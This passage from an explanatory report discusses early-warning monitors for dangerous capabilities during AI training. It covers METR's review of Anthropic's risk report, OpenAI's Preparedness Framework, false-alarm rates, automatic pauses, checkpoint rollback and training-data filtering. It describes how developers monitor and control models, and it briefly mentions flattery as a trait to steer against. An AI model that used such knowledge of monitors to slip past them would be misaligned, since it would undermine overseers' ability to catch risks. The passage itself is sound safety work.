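Even when a company sets a threshold in advance, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, assessed the August report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

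An internal alarm would not have settled that question. One of the policy's criteria for automated research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. Meeting this criterion depends on how a company uses many models over time, so a model does not acquire the capability at any single training step.

OpenAI faces a different timing problem. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning allow the company to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates, along with deeper expert reviews, which happen less often according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for European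 Union rules.

Early warnings give less time to act in shorter training runs. If a capability appeared on day five of an update, a lead of 15.7% would give about 19 hours' warning. That might be enough time to stop the run, but not to build new safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI expects safeguards for stronger models to need a new level of planning across the organisation.

Warnings during training matter most for capabilities in OpenAI's highest category, Critical, which covers new kinds of risk. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* reports that Critical capabilities may require strong safeguards while a model is in development. For the High category, which covers increases in existing risks, safeguards must be in place before deployment. A test at the end of training could therefore be too late for a Critical capability, even if it is early enough for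 a High one.

### Responses to long, short or no notice

The best response depends on how much notice a developer can expect.

| Response | A week or more of notice | Hours or days of notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a named capability | Time for full tests | Useful if the alarm triggers an automatic response | Detects the capability after it appears |
| More frequent readings | Little extra benefit | Recovers time lost between readings | Reduces how long the capability goes unnoticed |
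| Safety margins | Allow for an uncertain date | Start precautions sooner | Put safeguards in place before training |
| Automatic pause | Optional | Stops training before the capability appears | Limits further training |
| Forecasts from smaller models | Help choose what to monitor | Indicate when to watch closely | May be the only advance notice |

**Monitoring a named capability.** Howe suggests that laboratories repeat his procedure, from finding a precursor to testing the alarm on blocked runs, for each capability they name. He trained 118 language models to study one ability, which took little compute because the models were tiny. Repeating the procedure for dozens of capabilities in larger models would take a lot of compute, and it would not cover capabilities that nobody had named.

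**More frequent readings.** Recording a few scores every hour takes far less storage than saving the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so hourly copies over 60 days would need about 2,900 terabytes, compared with 120 for daily copies. But more frequent readings also make it more likely that random noise will set off the alarm. If each reading had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 6% over 60 daily readings and about 76% over 1,440 hourly readings. Requiring several high readings in a row would reduce this chance but delay the alarm.

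A developer can leave a safety margin, acting before a capability becomes dangerous, by planning for the earliest date in a forecast or by setting a low trigger on a behavioural test. Some of these precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. Margins also work poorly for sudden changes. Suppose a developer acts at 10% accuracy and considers the capability dangerous at 50%. If accuracy rises from 10% to 50% in two days, a weekly test has only a 29% chance of falling within that rise.

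Pausing training when the monitor raises an alarm solves much of the problem of short warning times, because the model gets no closer to the capability while staff analyse the alarm. Even a few hours' warning could be enough if the monitor runs continuously and the pause needs nobody's approval.

Pausing for false alarms would delay training. If a developer monitors 20 capabilities, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm during the run, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The average is one false alarm per run, so pausing three days for each would add an average of 5% to a 60-day run. Managers under pressure to finish might then override the alarms. Anthropic has not committed to automatic pauses of this kind. In cases that its specific commitments don't cover, it promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

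A developer also needs a plan for after the pause, since resuming the same training would probably produce the same capability. Barez and colleagues propose a four-step loop:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint.
2. Define in advance the acceptable range and the response if the model leaves it.
3. Intervene, for instance by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Test whether the capability is gone and stays gone as training continues.

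Even a late alarm has some value, because the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. If the alarm comes two days after the capability appears, the developer loses those two days of training, plus any time spent on analysis while the run continued. But going back can't undo harm the model has already done.

No published system carries out the whole loop at scale. The closest examples come from fine-tuning, where researchers track how far a model's activations move in a direction linked to a trait such as flattery. Steering the activations during training can limit how much of the trait the model picks up.

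Forecasts made from smaller models before the large run give only probabilities and may require a costly intermediate model, but false alarms cost less at this stage. Barez and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a model will memorise a particular piece of text. A missed warning means training a full-sized model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A developer can therefore use a more sensitive alarm before the large run than during it, when every false alarm interrupts expensive training.

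Forecasting can also help after training. Some harmful behaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Researchers have estimated the risk of such behaviour from the most worrying responses in a small sample of queries, and could extrapolate to use on a scale up to a thousand times larger. These forecasts can warn of what might happen after release, but the model already has the ability when they are made.

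A developer who expects no warning is safest acting as though the capability will appear. That means having safeguards ready before training starts and restricting access to new checkpoints until staff have tested them. These precautions slow the work down and are wasted if the capability never appears.

Another option is to leave the relevant knowledge out of the training data, as Deep Ignorance did. A later method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It does less damage to useful abilities and worked better as models grew across a hundredfold range of scale. But in one experiment, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise the personal information that remained. Filtering also requires developers to know which data a capability depends on, and nobody has shown that it stays effective and affordable for the largest models.
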